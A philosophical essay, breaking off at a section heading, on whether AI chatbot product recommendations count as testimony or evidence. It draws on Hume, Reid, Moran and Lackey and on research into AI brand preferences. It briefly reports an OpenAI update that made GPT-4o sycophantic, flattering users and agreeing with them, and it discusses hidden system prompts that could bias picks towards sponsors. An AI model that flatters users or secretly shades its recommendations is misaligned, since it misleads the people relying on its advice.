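# Testimony without a testifier and whether AI recommendations can count as evidence

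## What an AI endorsement is and who stands behind it

An AI endorsement, or AI recommendation, is a statement from an AI system that favours a product, plan, person or claim. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini what to buy, read, believe or do, and the replies often resemble what a well-informed friend would say. A friend who recommends something either believes in it or is misleading, and may lose some standing if the advice turns out badly. It is much less clear whether anything comparable holds for a chatbot, so it is also unclear what a person learns from its recommendation. This problem belongs mainly to the epistemology of testimony, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things by being told them, though economists, psychologists and lawyers have taken up parts of it.

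Suppose a person with a small flat and a long-haired dog asks a chatbot which of two vacuum cleaners, A or B, to buy, and it answers "my pick is A". Similar wording appears in an example from *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), in which someone asks which phone has the best camera. ChatGPT's answer included the words "my pick right now is", followed by an iPhone, while Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that accompany many search results, described an Oppo phone as "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". Google's wording attributes the judgment to raters, but ChatGPT's is phrased as a personal preference, and it is not obvious whose preference that could be.

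### Testimony, assertion and endorsement

Philosophers use "testimony" more broadly than courts do, for any case of telling someone that something is so, and for the way of learning that rests on being told. Nearly everything a person knows about history comes this way. A testifier is the person who does the telling and can answer for it afterwards. More precise definitions differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects several. On the simplest, testifying that something is so is the same as asserting it. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 definition is stricter. The statement must be evidence, and the speaker must offer it as evidence and have the competence, authority or credentials to make it truly. The statement must also bear on an open question for people who need evidence. The vacuum buyer plainly has an open question, but it is harder to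 settle whether anyone offers "my pick is A" as evidence.

Jennifer Lackey (2008) distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires a speaker who reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying information. A chatbot's sentence could count as hearer testimony with no intention behind it, provided that generating text is an act of communication, which is open to dispute.

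The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. "A is quieter than B" has the form of an assertion. "My pick is A" can report that the speaker prefers A and also convey that A is the better machine for this buyer. The theory of advice mostly concerns the second claim. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, quotes John Searle's remark that advising is "more like telling you what is best for you" than like making a request, and Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's view that an adviser expresses a belief that the action is a good idea and in the hearer's interest. Advice also differs from an order in that it must be justified by facts that held before it was given. A teenager whose parent advises against a third beer can ask what would be so bad about it, and if the parent has no good reply, the parent should withdraw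 the advice. By the same standard, the buyer may ask why A is the better machine.

A sincere speaker says only what they believe and recommends only what they favour. J. L. Austin, who founded speech act theory, compared lying to making a promise with no intention of keeping it. On Bach and Harnish's account, a sincere recommender believes that A is in the buyer's interest. A salesperson who thinks B would suit the buyer better but recommends A for the commission is therefore insincere, even if A later proves to be the better machine.

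"Endorsement" and "recommendation" mean the same thing here, but American advertising law uses "endorsement" more narrowly. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) confine the word to promotional messages that consumers are likely to take as the views of someone other than the sponsoring advertiser. A film critic's review becomes an endorsement in this sense only when the film's producer puts an excerpt in an advertisement. An announcer whom the public knows only as a drug company's spokesperson does not endorse the drug, since nobody takes the praise for the announcer's own opinion. Like the review on its own, an AI's statement "My pick is A" would seem to fall outside the legal definition when no advertiser is involved.

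A stake is what a speaker, or someone behind the speaker, gains or loses by what is said. A friend who recommends a vacuum cleaner has a reason to be careful, because they will hear about it for years if it breaks, while a salesperson on commission has a reason to shade the truth. On Mark Jary's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry on assertion, part of what makes an utterance an assertion is a stake of the first kind, namely that people can impose sanctions for misleading assertions.

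### Trust and reliance

Suppose A loses its suction after a month. A buyer who had taken a friend's advice might feel let down by the friend, especially on learning that the friend had given the matter no thought. Annette Baier used this reaction to distinguish trust from mere reliance, since trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example that people rely on alarm clocks, but a clock cannot betray anyone by breaking. In Richard Holton's account, to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which one can do while having doubts. Katherine Hawley describes trust as reliance "plus some extra factor".

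Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier says we count on the other person's goodwill, while Russell Hardin says we count on their interest in keeping up the relationship. Some theorists add nothing and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, so for them "trusting" a chatbot is no more puzzling than trusting a ladder. On Baier's view, the buyer can only rely on the chatbot, but may still trust the company that runs it and feel let down by that company. The difference between trust and reliance also affects conduct. Beyond some point, monitoring a person means trusting that person less, but the buyer can check "my pick is A" against three test reports without wronging anyone.

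### How "my pick is A" comes about

The process that produces an AI recommendation begins long before the buyer asks a question. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that deploys it in a product. They may be the same company, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A sponsor pays for promotion. People who write web pages supply much of the material the model draws on, often without knowing it.

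A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, including product reviews, advertising copy and forum arguments. The people who wrote that text influence the result, and so does the developer, who decides what to include. After this stage of training, a model can already plausibly continue "of the two I would choose", because many people have written such sentences about vacuum cleaners they owned.

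The process can also leave a model with consistent preferences. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, collected recommendations from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on a range of topics and noted which brand or other entity appeared most often in each model's top five for each topic. On average across topics, that entity appeared in 75.9% of GPT's answers, 71.2% of Gemini's and 70.3% of DeepSeek's. A consistent preference is not in itself an error, since the preferred brand may be a good one. We also can't tell from these percentages whether the preference came from the original text or from a later stage.

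That later stage adjusts the model towards answers that score well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's routine. The company fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses from humans or existing models. It then has the model write answers to prompts, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this probably helped make the model markedly sycophantic, that is, prone to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company concluded that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. If a buyer has already hinted at liking A, the model might therefore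 answer "my pick is A" partly because of the hint. The developer controls this step by weighting the signals, and users influence it diffusely through their clicks.

The model receives the buyer's question together with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the buyer usually does not see. A shop that runs its own assistant could use the system prompt to favour its own brand, and a sponsor could pay an operator to add a line favouring the sponsor's. Changes to a system prompt take effect quickly. To make GPT-4o less flattering, OpenAI changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night, then on Monday began the slower return to the older version of the model.

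Many chatbots also search the web at this point. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface to compare the pages a search returned with the pages the answer cited. On average, a search returned about 37 pages and the answer cited about three. This comparison cannot establish which pages, cited or not, affected the wording. The makers of A and B can tailor their pages to show up in AI answers, a practice researchers call generative engine optimisation. Contracts also affect which sources are available. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer brings in material from Politico and Business Insider. Sellers accounted for about a third of the domains shown as sources in Google's AI Overviews, with retailers and marketplaces at 17.8% and manufacturers and brands at 16.1%, by the researchers' own exploratory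 classification.

The model then generates its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each system 117 product questions three times, typically about two hours apart. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only about 18% of their products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A model may also well recommend the same brand each time but different products from it. Still, the buyer could ask again a few hours later and read "my pick is B", with no explanation for the change, which we would expect from a friend.

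### Having no stake and being free of influence

A chatbot that earns no commission can still give biased advice. The language model plausibly has no stake of its own, since it owns no shares in a vacuum cleaner company and has no friendships at risk if A breaks down. But a shop, a manufacturer or the developer may have a stake in the answer and can influence it.

*Testimony Without a Testifier*, a blog essay by sotto voce on AI and testimony, retells a case of Lackey's. Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while out boating. She did see one and believes that she did, but she is also starting a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca whatever she had seen. Lackey concludes that Phil therefore does not gain knowledge from her report, even though it is true. Now suppose that a loudspeaker on the quay plays a recording of Jill's report to passers-by. The loudspeaker has nothing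 to gain from anyone's belief in orcas, but that does not make the report better evidence. The same applies to a chatbot whose system prompt calls for A.

Influence doesn't necessarily make an answer unreliable. A developer that worries about its reputation has a reason to test its model's recommendations and correct the bad ones, which helps the buyer. The buyer needs to know whether the model would have recommended B if B had been the better machine for the flat and the dog.

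In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. Under that policy, the maker of B can buy an ad near the words "my pick is A" without changing the pick. The promise covers advertising, but not manufacturers that rewrite their product pages with chatbots in mind, or the influence of user ratings in training.

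It is easier to find parties who influenced the AI's endorsement than one who stands behind it. The sotto voce essay traces the chain of dependence backwards, looking for someone who knows the claim to be true, and finds nobody. The developers never made this particular claim, the training text can't know anything, and the users who rated other answers did not write this one. One reply is that the company is the testifier. Philosophers of group testimony discuss a 2002 report by the United Nations Population Commission whose members had divided the research, so that no member believed some of its combined findings until the report came out. The Commission still seems to have testified to them. A chatbot company might likewise testify to things that none of its employees has ever thought about. The parallel is imperfect, because the Commission compiled its report and released it as its own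 work, whereas nobody at the company sees the vacuum cleaner answer before the buyer does.

### Three questions about one sentence

Whether the buyer should believe "my pick is A" involves three questions. The first is whether the sentence is testimony at all, which depends on whether anyone, or anything, asserts it. The second is how much evidence it gives. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the recommendation is if A is the better choice than if it is not. If a system prompt guarantees the answer A, the recommendation is equally probable in both cases, so the ratio is one and the buyer learns nothing about the vacuum cleaners. The third is what would make it reasonable to rely on the answer, such as a track record, a disclosure of who paid, or a company that will answer for mistakes. Philosophers already dispute how much of this a hearer needs before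 believing a human speaker.

We can ask separately whether something is testimony, whether it is evidence, whether a person has reason to trust it, and whether it is strong enough to act on. A thermometer gives good evidence of the temperature although nobody testifies. Someone whom everyone knows to be wildly wrong about spontaneous combustion can testify that it happens all the time without giving the listener any evidence. A chatbot's picks might be excellent, but if the buyer has no way of telling, relying on them would be a lucky guess. A buyer with a thirty-day right of return may reasonably act on weak evidence about a vacuum cleaner, though the same evidence would be far too little for choosing a surgeon.

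## Philosophical arguments about why to believe a speaker

A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel usually believes the answer without knowing whether the stranger is honest or knows the town. Most people find this reasonable, but philosophers have disagreed about why since the eighteenth century, when David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposite explanations. The disagreement matters for the vacuum cleaner buyer because only some of the explanations would work if the source were a chatbot rather than a person.

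### Hume, Fricker and the need for evidence

Hume thought that we should believe testimony on the same basis as any other sign, and that we credit witnesses and historians because we are "accustomed to find a conformity" between their reports and the facts. Philosophers call his successors reductionists because they hold that the right to believe a speaker reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, a buyer hears a friend say that A is quieter than B, remembers that the friend has usually been right about appliances, and infers that A probably is quieter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no "undefeated defeater", meaning an unanswered reason for doubt.

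Global reductionists look for evidence that people in general tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect it. To check Alice's word I might ask Bill, and to check Bill's I might ask Carly, but I would have to keep asking people forever or eventually rely on Alice again. Checking the facts myself would mean confirming a great deal of history, medicine and biology. Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability, since people report their own taste in music far more reliably than they report on politics. She defends local reductionism, which says the hearer needs reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion.

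Small children are a problem for Fricker's version because they learn from their parents long before they can check what their parents say, so she exempts them from the requirement. The stranger giving directions is also a difficult case, though a traveller may know enough about the situation, if not about the stranger, to expect an honest answer. Another objection is that much of the evidence from psychology suggests people are poor at noticing when someone is saying something false. *Deception detection research* describes a common belief that liars give themselves away because they fear being caught. The buyer can't look for an averted gaze in a chatbot, but that cue was probably unreliable anyway.

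Reductionists can accept a recommender with nothing at stake, since they need only evidence that its recommendations are good. But this evidence can be hard to get. A chatbot's published accuracy score is itself testimony from whoever ran the test, so on the strict version of reductionism the buyer must eventually support it with evidence that isn't testimony. The buyer's own experience may be limited to two or three purchases. On Fricker's version, a chatbot's good answers about grammar would also be only weak evidence that it gives good advice about vacuum cleaners.

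### Reid, Burge and belief by default

Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to believe what they are told. He argued that if they had to examine every statement before accepting it, most could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what they hear. Non-reductionists who follow him, including Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Reid defended this by comparing testimony with perception. We trust our eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought God or nature had similarly given people a tendency to tell the truth and to believe others, along with some sense of when to be suspicious. Burge appeals to reason instead of human nature. He argues that an intelligible message presented as true is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth when nothing interferes.

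Critics say that non-reductionism makes people gullible. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report but no reason to accept it either, and believing it seems irrational. Some non-reductionists respond by requiring hearers to stay alert for signs that a report is untrustworthy. Lackey's middle position requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have enough positive reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational.

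Burge's principle does not refer to the speaker's interests. Self-interest is the obvious reason a rational speaker might say something false, so a source without interests would, if anything, give less reason for doubt. This supports believing a chatbot only if the chatbot is a rational source, which is discussed next. Reid's version is harder to extend to chatbots because a language model's habits come from human writing, including advertisements, and from later training that can reward flattery. What buyers already know might also override the default of believing a speaker. Someone who has read about the sycophantic GPT-4o update has some reason for doubt, but a general doubt doesn't always stop people from believing a particular claim. For example, people know that salespeople exaggerate and still believe a shop assistant about the opening hours.

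### Telling and taking responsibility

J. L. Austin remarked in 1946 that saying "I know" is like promising. Someone who accepts a promise may make plans based on it, and a person who says "I know" lightly may be responsible for getting others into trouble. Philosophers who hold the assurance view develop this idea. They think a speaker gives a hearer reason to believe something by taking responsibility for its truth.

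Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, begins with a woman who tells a man that it is noon when he plainly needs to know the time. If he treats this as no reason to believe that it's noon, he slights her, unless he doubts only her watch. If he had merely overheard her telling somebody else, he could have ignored the remark without slighting her. Hinchman explains the difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust, which the man refuses only in the first case. On this account, a speaker tells a hearer something when she intends him to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it.

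Richard Moran reaches a similar view by asking why words should matter if all we want is information. He sets it out in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, which develops an idea of Angus Ross's, and approaches it through sincerity in *Problems of Sincerity* (Moran 2005).

1. Suppose that a speaker's words matter only as evidence of the speaker's beliefs, and that those beliefs matter only as evidence of the facts.
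2. We would then do as well, or better, to learn the beliefs without any words. Plotinus imagined souls in heaven who do this, and who have no need of speech.
3. Words would in fact be rather poor evidence, since speakers choose them and can choose them to mislead. Even a sincere speaker can be wrong about what they themselves believe.
4. But words can provide something that a view into the mind would not. We may see from a man's face that he is sorry and still want an apology, because in apologising he owns up to his remorse and addresses it to us.
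5. Someone who tells us a fact similarly presents themselves as accountable for our believing it, and takes on the burden of explaining or defending it. Evidence has no such requirement. A fingerprint shows that someone was in the room whether or not they meant to leave it.
6. A hearer's reason for believing a speaker therefore differs in kind from evidence. It exists because the speaker made the utterance a reason, by assuming responsibility for its truth.

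The comparison with apology seems to me the weak point. An apology can be valuable without telling us anything new, because we want acknowledgement from it. It doesn't follow that a speaker's acknowledgement of responsibility makes a claim about vacuum cleaners more likely to be true. Moran doesn't think every assurance is a good reason to believe. In a passage Schmitt quotes in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran says this also depends on whether the speaker is sincere and formed the belief responsibly.

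Benjamin McMyler and Paul Faulkner hold related views. McMyler emphasises that a hearer who has accepted someone's word may pass challenges back to the speaker. If a neighbour disputes that A is quieter, the buyer can say "ask my friend". Faulkner starts from a conflict of interest between speakers, who want to influence people, and hearers, who want to be informed. A hearer therefore needs some reason to take a particular speaker's word, and Faulkner thinks trust can supply one. A person who openly depends on a friend expects that dependence to move the friend to take care.

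If a recommender with nothing at stake is also unable to take responsibility, it does badly on all these accounts. No one has invited the buyer's trust, and if a neighbour challenges the recommendation, the buyer has no one to refer the neighbour to. On Moran's account, the buyer would have to work out alone what "my pick is A" is worth. The sentence could still be useful. Hinchman allows that a hearer with evidence of a speaker's reliability can treat the speaker as a "truth-gauge", which would be rude to a friend but presumably not to a chatbot.

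Hinchman's discussion of how speakers withdraw an invitation also fits chatbots well. Suppose someone corrects a companion about the history of the Liar Paradox, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names an ancient book to look in. According to Hinchman, the speaker is still asserting the correction but is no longer telling it to the companion, who is now supposed to rely on the book. A chatbot answer with links and a notice to check important information works in much the same way. Even if a company could give its word through a chatbot, it might be using such a notice to decline to do so.

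### The eavesdropper and the unreliable friend

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view involves an eavesdropper. Ben and Kate think they are alone in their office building, and Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. This is true, and Ben has excellent grounds for it. Earl, who is listening outside, knows as much as Kate does about Ben's reliability, and neither has any reason for doubt. Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, but Earl seems to have exactly as good a reason to believe that the boss is having an affair.

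Assurance theorists have replied that Kate, unlike Earl, could resent Ben in a special way if he turned out to be untrustworthy, and that Ben could feel slighted if Kate refused to believe him, but not if Earl did. Schmitt accepts these differences but denies that they bear on whether the affair is happening. I think he is right. Kate has a ground for complaint that Earl lacks, but it is useful mostly after things have gone wrong.

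Moran replies that Earl learns something only because Ben was addressing someone. If we overhear the words "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", we can't begin to judge the speaker's reliability about Spanish weather until we know whether the speaker was telling anyone anything. Schmitt answers that if you overheard someone answering a question, assumed they were informing the questioner, and then found out that it was an oral exam, you would not conclude that you had never had any reason to believe the answer. You might lower your confidence if the candidate was a beginner and the question hard. So Moran has a point that hearers must know roughly what sort of utterance they are dealing with, but it need not be an assurance.

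The opposite problem arises when a friend gives a sincere assurance but is unreliable. If the friend who swears A is quiet has become hard of hearing without noticing, the friend has taken full responsibility, yet the buyer has gained very little reason to think A is quiet. Moran could call the assurance a bad reason, and Hinchman says that trusting an untrustworthy speaker is unreasonable. These answers are sensible, but Lackey objects that once reliability decides whether the reason is any good, it is unclear what the assurance contributes.

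Schmitt also questions whether an invitation to trust could give the right kind of reason for belief. Suppose you accept a speaker's invitation, and a third person then credibly threatens to hurt you if you trust that speaker. The threat gives you a strong reason not to trust the speaker, but no evidence about whether the speaker's claim is true. If the threat can outweigh the reason you got by accepting the invitation, then that reason was practical, like the reason to turn up for a dinner you agreed to attend. An assurance theorist could reply that not all reasons for belief must bear on truth, but most people choosing a vacuum cleaner want reasons to think a recommendation is true.

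When a chatbot draws on a forum post in which one dog owner recommends A to another, the buyer is in a position like that of Earl, the eavesdropper. The poster gave the buyer no assurance, and the buyer can't complain to anyone on the forum. If Earl has as much reason to believe what he hears as Kate does, the missing assurance is no reason to dismiss the recommendation. The buyer should worry instead about whether the chatbot reported the post accurately and whether the poster owned the machine.

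### Learning from words

Lackey holds that we learn from what people say, whatever they believe. Philosophy Now's review of her book *Learning from Words* contrasts this "statement view" with the more common "belief view", on which words are only a means of expressing the speaker's private beliefs. Her cases separate a speaker's words from the speaker's beliefs.

sotto voce retells the case of Bertha, a consistent liar. Because of a brain injury, she believes that every deer she sees is a horse, and she then always says that she saw a deer. Her neighbour Henry, who has good evidence that her reports are accurate, asks what she saw on the hiking trail, and she says a deer. Lackey thinks that Henry now knows there was a deer, although Bertha doesn't know it and was insincere when she said it. Her report is reliable because her mistake and her lie cancel out. This pattern is stable, and Henry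 has the same evidence of her accuracy as he would have for an ordinary honest neighbour, even though he may seem to have been lucky.

Stella, a creationist teacher, does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she teaches her fourth-grade class what the textbooks say. Her pupils seem to learn it from her, although she doesn't know it herself. This counts against the view that testimony only passes on knowledge the speaker already has. It doesn't show that knowledge can come from nowhere, since biologists had already worked out the facts in her lesson. *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* (Ólafsson, 2025) defends a weaker requirement, that someone in the chain must have had at least some genuine success in finding out. A reviewer who measured the noise of both machines would meet this requirement for the claim that A is quieter. It is harder to find anyone who meets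 it for the claim that A suits this particular flat and dog, if the chatbot was the first to produce that judgment.

In Lackey's "almost a liar" case, Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca. She did see one, but she would have said so anyway to promote her whale-watching business. Her report is true, like Bertha's, and unlike Bertha she is sincere. But Phil has less reason to believe Jill, because he would have heard the same thing whatever was in the water.

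The cases suggest a test, which is whether the source would have made the claim if it were false. Bertha would not have reported a deer if there had been none. If biologists had found something else, the textbooks would probably have been different, and so would Stella's lesson. Jill fails the test. The test doesn't depend on sincerity or belief, so it can easily be applied to a chatbot. Suppose B were the better machine for the flat and the dog, and the reviews and measurements reflected this. The chatbot would still have answered "my pick is A" if an operator's hidden instruction fixed the answer, or if the model always named the best-selling brand. A model that always named the best-selling brand would often be right, since best-sellers are often good, but the buyer would learn from its picks only what sells.

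sotto voce suspects that AI answers are generally like Jill's report, because a model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. This runs together the tone of an answer and its content. A railway announcement sounds the same whichever platform it names, and passengers still learn where to stand. If the chatbot would have said "my pick is B" in the same confident voice had B been better, the answer passes. The uniform tone does deprive the buyer of a warning that a hesitant friend would give, so it makes mistakes harder to spot.

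Buyers can run only a crude version of the test. They might ask again, this time specifying hard floors and no pets, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should. They might also hint that they already like B, which should not change the recommendation. These checks reveal something about how the answer depends on the question. It is much harder to find out how the answer depends on the vacuum cleaners themselves, because nobody can temporarily improve B to see whether the recommendation changes.

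To gain knowledge from testimony, a hearer must also be responsive to evidence against the speaker. Lackey describes a man so infatuated with a friend that he would believe anything the friend said, despite massive evidence that the friend was lying. He doesn't gain knowledge even from the friend's true and well-founded reports, because he would have believed them if they were false. A buyer who accepts every chatbot answer is in a similar position, however good the answers are.

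### Experts and instruments

Chatbot users often ask about things they could not check even with time and effort. John Hardwig wrote about people who depend on experts in this way. As sotto voce explains his account, a layperson who believes a physicist relies on a chain that ends with someone who has done the experiments and understands the theory. The layperson can't judge the physics, but can reasonably ask whether the physicist is biased, acting in good faith or under pressure to say something, and whether other experts agree.

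sotto voce thinks that these checks carry over badly to AI, since a model has neither good nor bad faith. I would say that about half of them survive. The buyer can still ask who benefits from the pick and who was in a position to influence it, though the company may not answer. The check on agreement is weaker than it seems. Five chatbots that all recommend A may have learned from the same reviews, in which case asking the fifth adds little.

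If a chatbot is not a speaker, the alternative is to treat it as an instrument. Sanford Goldberg distinguishes beliefs based on testimony from beliefs based on instruments, such as believing it's noon after looking at a clock. In *Relying on Others* (2010) he argues that when we accept a person's word, the quality of our belief depends partly on how well the speaker formed theirs, as if a single process of reasoning ran through both people. He does not extend this to clocks, which can be inaccurate but do not reason.

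People still don't have to test every clock before relying on it. In later work, Goldberg points to the social practices around instruments. Travellers can rely on a station clock because someone has the job of keeping it right and passengers would complain if it were wrong. Similar arrangements exist for thermometers and petrol pumps. The arrangements for chatbots are much newer, and a buyer can't assume that anyone checks a model's recommendations the way an inspector checks a pump.

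Goldberg has also written about learning from silence. Someone may conclude that no weapons of mass destruction were found in Iraq, since they would have heard by now if any had been. A buyer who reads a chatbot's three paragraphs praising A, with no mention of a safety recall, may likewise conclude that there was no recall. This inference is good only if the chatbot would have mentioned one, which is a separate question from whether its praise is accurate.

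### What a speaker's stake adds

For a reductionist, a speaker's stake is one more piece of evidence about whether to believe them. A friend's fear of reproach makes a recommendation better evidence, and a salesperson's commission makes it worse. Schmitt rejects the assurance view but grants that an assurance weakly indicates truth. People who are willing to answer for a claim are usually confident of it, and confident people are right somewhat more often. An assurance is evidence because the speaker can lose something by giving it. A model risks nothing when a chatbot produces the words "I'm confident that A is the one", so they provide less of this kind of evidence than the same words from a friend. A shop could provide some by promising to refund anyone who disliked its assistant's pick.

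Non-reductionists think we may believe a speaker by default, even one with nothing at stake. For them, an interest in the outcome matters mainly as a reason for doubt, and they would want to know about the shop's interests as much as the model's.

The assurance theorists need a speaker who can take responsibility, but that speaker need not have anything to lose. A dying man who is beyond any penalty can still give his word about where he hid the money. Conversely, a law might fine a company for every bad recommendation even if no one there had told the buyer anything. Hinchman does say that telling puts something at stake. He means that the speaker risks not being recognised as worthy of trust and the hearer risks having been unreasonable to trust, and a fine would create neither risk.

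On Lackey's account, a speaker's stake matters only if it affects what the speaker says. Jill's business interest undermines her report even though the report is true. Stella presumably has a job to keep, which gives her a reason to stick to the textbook, and her pupils benefit. Bertha has nothing to gain or lose, yet Henry can rely on her completely. If a developer lost money on every bad vacuum cleaner its chatbot recommended, the buyer would be better off only if that led the developer to test the recommendations and fix them. If the developer simply paid, the recommendation "my pick is A" would be no more reliable than before.

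## Philosophical arguments about whether an AI can assert or be sincere

A friend who tells the buyer "my pick is A" has asserted something even if the friend is lying, so sincerity is a separate question from assertion. When a chatbot produces the same words, whether anyone has asserted anything depends on what an assertion is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### What it takes to assert something

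On one long-standing view, to assert something is to express a belief. Paul Grice held that a speaker means something by intending the hearer to believe it partly because the hearer recognises that intention. In John Searle's account, the sincerity condition on assertion is that the speaker believes what they say. A liar breaks this condition but still asserts, because the liar wants the hearer to think it is met. A friend who secretly prefers B can therefore assert "my pick is A". A chatbot raises a more basic doubt, since it may have no preference to reveal or hide. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly sees no good reason in the way chatbots are built to suppose that they have intentions, beliefs or knowledge, although theories of conversation rely heavily on all three.

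Timothy Williamson instead treats assertion as something like a move in a game, defined by the rule that one should assert only what one knows. Someone who breaks the rule still asserts, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. A friend who says "my pick is A" after a glance at the box has broken the rule even if A is the better machine. The account may seem to suit machines, since a chess program can make an illegal move without believing anything, but the rule binds only those who are playing the game. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, who argue that ChatGPT cannot assert because every norm of assertion requires a speaker who can take responsibility for the truth of what it says.

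Charles Sanders Peirce and Robert Brandom thought of assertion as a commitment. Peirce compared it to taking an oath before a notary, which exposes the speaker to penalties if the statement is false. Brandom emphasises that the speaker must give reasons if someone challenges the claim. Chatbots do this quite well. If the buyer asks why, the chatbot lists A's advantages, and if the buyer points out that A is heavy and the flat is on the fourth floor, it may withdraw the recommendation and apologise. But it does not seem to lose anything by having been wrong, so whether it can assert on the commitment view depends largely on whether giving reasons and withdrawing claims is enough.

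### Whether chatbots meet the conditions

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued in a 2020 handbook chapter that a machine's lack of a mind might not matter. An airport employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker is making an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement, it serves the same purpose, sounds the same and, they say, gives passengers knowledge for the same reason. They also introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for such machine statements but did not develop it much. They thought machines still differed from human speakers in some ways, such as not understanding puns and missing small errors that people notice at once. These differences matter much less now that chatbots can explain puns and proofread.

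Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce statements whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with. They think a language model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement, but one further trained for correctness may. A model trained mainly to please its users might not meet it, and a recommendation can easily please a user without being correct.

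According to Butlin and Viebahn, even a model trained for correctness cannot be sanctioned. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they consider a kind of sanction in which people track a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can mark down the answers of a chatbot such as Google's LaMDA or DeepMind's Sparrow and feed the marks back to it, but Butlin and Viebahn say such systems have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them.

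One objection is that a penalty matters only because it makes speakers careful. If a developer responds to complaints about bad picks by retraining the model, the picks may improve even though the model has suffered nothing. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that retraining is more like recalibrating a kitchen scale, which is not a sanction. Both points seem right. Retraining might make the model's recommendations more reliable for the buyer, as embarrassment does for a friend's advice, and the model might still not be asserting anything.

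Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies directly to the loudspeaker argument, and denies that the computer gives passengers knowledge in the same way as a cooperative speaker. The reply starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a joint activity in which people tailor what they say to its purpose. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", which is a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
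2. In an activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives this respect ought to return it, since otherwise they are freeloading.
3. We owe chatbots no such respect. If I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, I owe you an explanation, but if I close the browser tab while a chatbot is answering, I owe it nothing.
4. Chatbots therefore do not have discursive respect for us, and are not cooperative speakers.
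5. Assertion, when it works as it should, passes on knowledge through cooperation, so making assertions requires the ability to cooperate.
6. Present chatbots therefore cannot assert.

Small children seem to be a counterexample, since they assert things without being fully cooperative. Almotahari replies that they assert only in a loose, everyday sense, and reserves the word for the way of passing on knowledge that the argument describes. The move from the third step to the fourth seems to be a more serious problem. Developers might train a model to be strongly disposed to find out what the buyer needs and to get it right, and we might still owe the model no courtesy. Almotahari answers that such a disposition would not be respect, because respect in a joint activity creates an obligation to return it, and only something that can be hurt by disrespect can be owed respect. If so, we learn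 from the argument about the moral standing of chatbots, but rather little about the quality of their advice.

Almotahari allows that a chatbot can pass on knowledge without asserting, perhaps as a reliable clock does or as monkeys do when they signal to one another. A hearer can also learn from an uncooperative person, given independent evidence that what the person says is reliable. So even if chatbots cannot assert, the buyer could still learn from "my pick is A" that A is the better machine.

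Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right ones. Their opponents reply that a word can get its meaning from the community of people who use it, whatever is going on in the system that produces it. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a buyer can read "A has the strongest suction" as an ordinary English sentence and check whether it is true.

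### The company as the speaker

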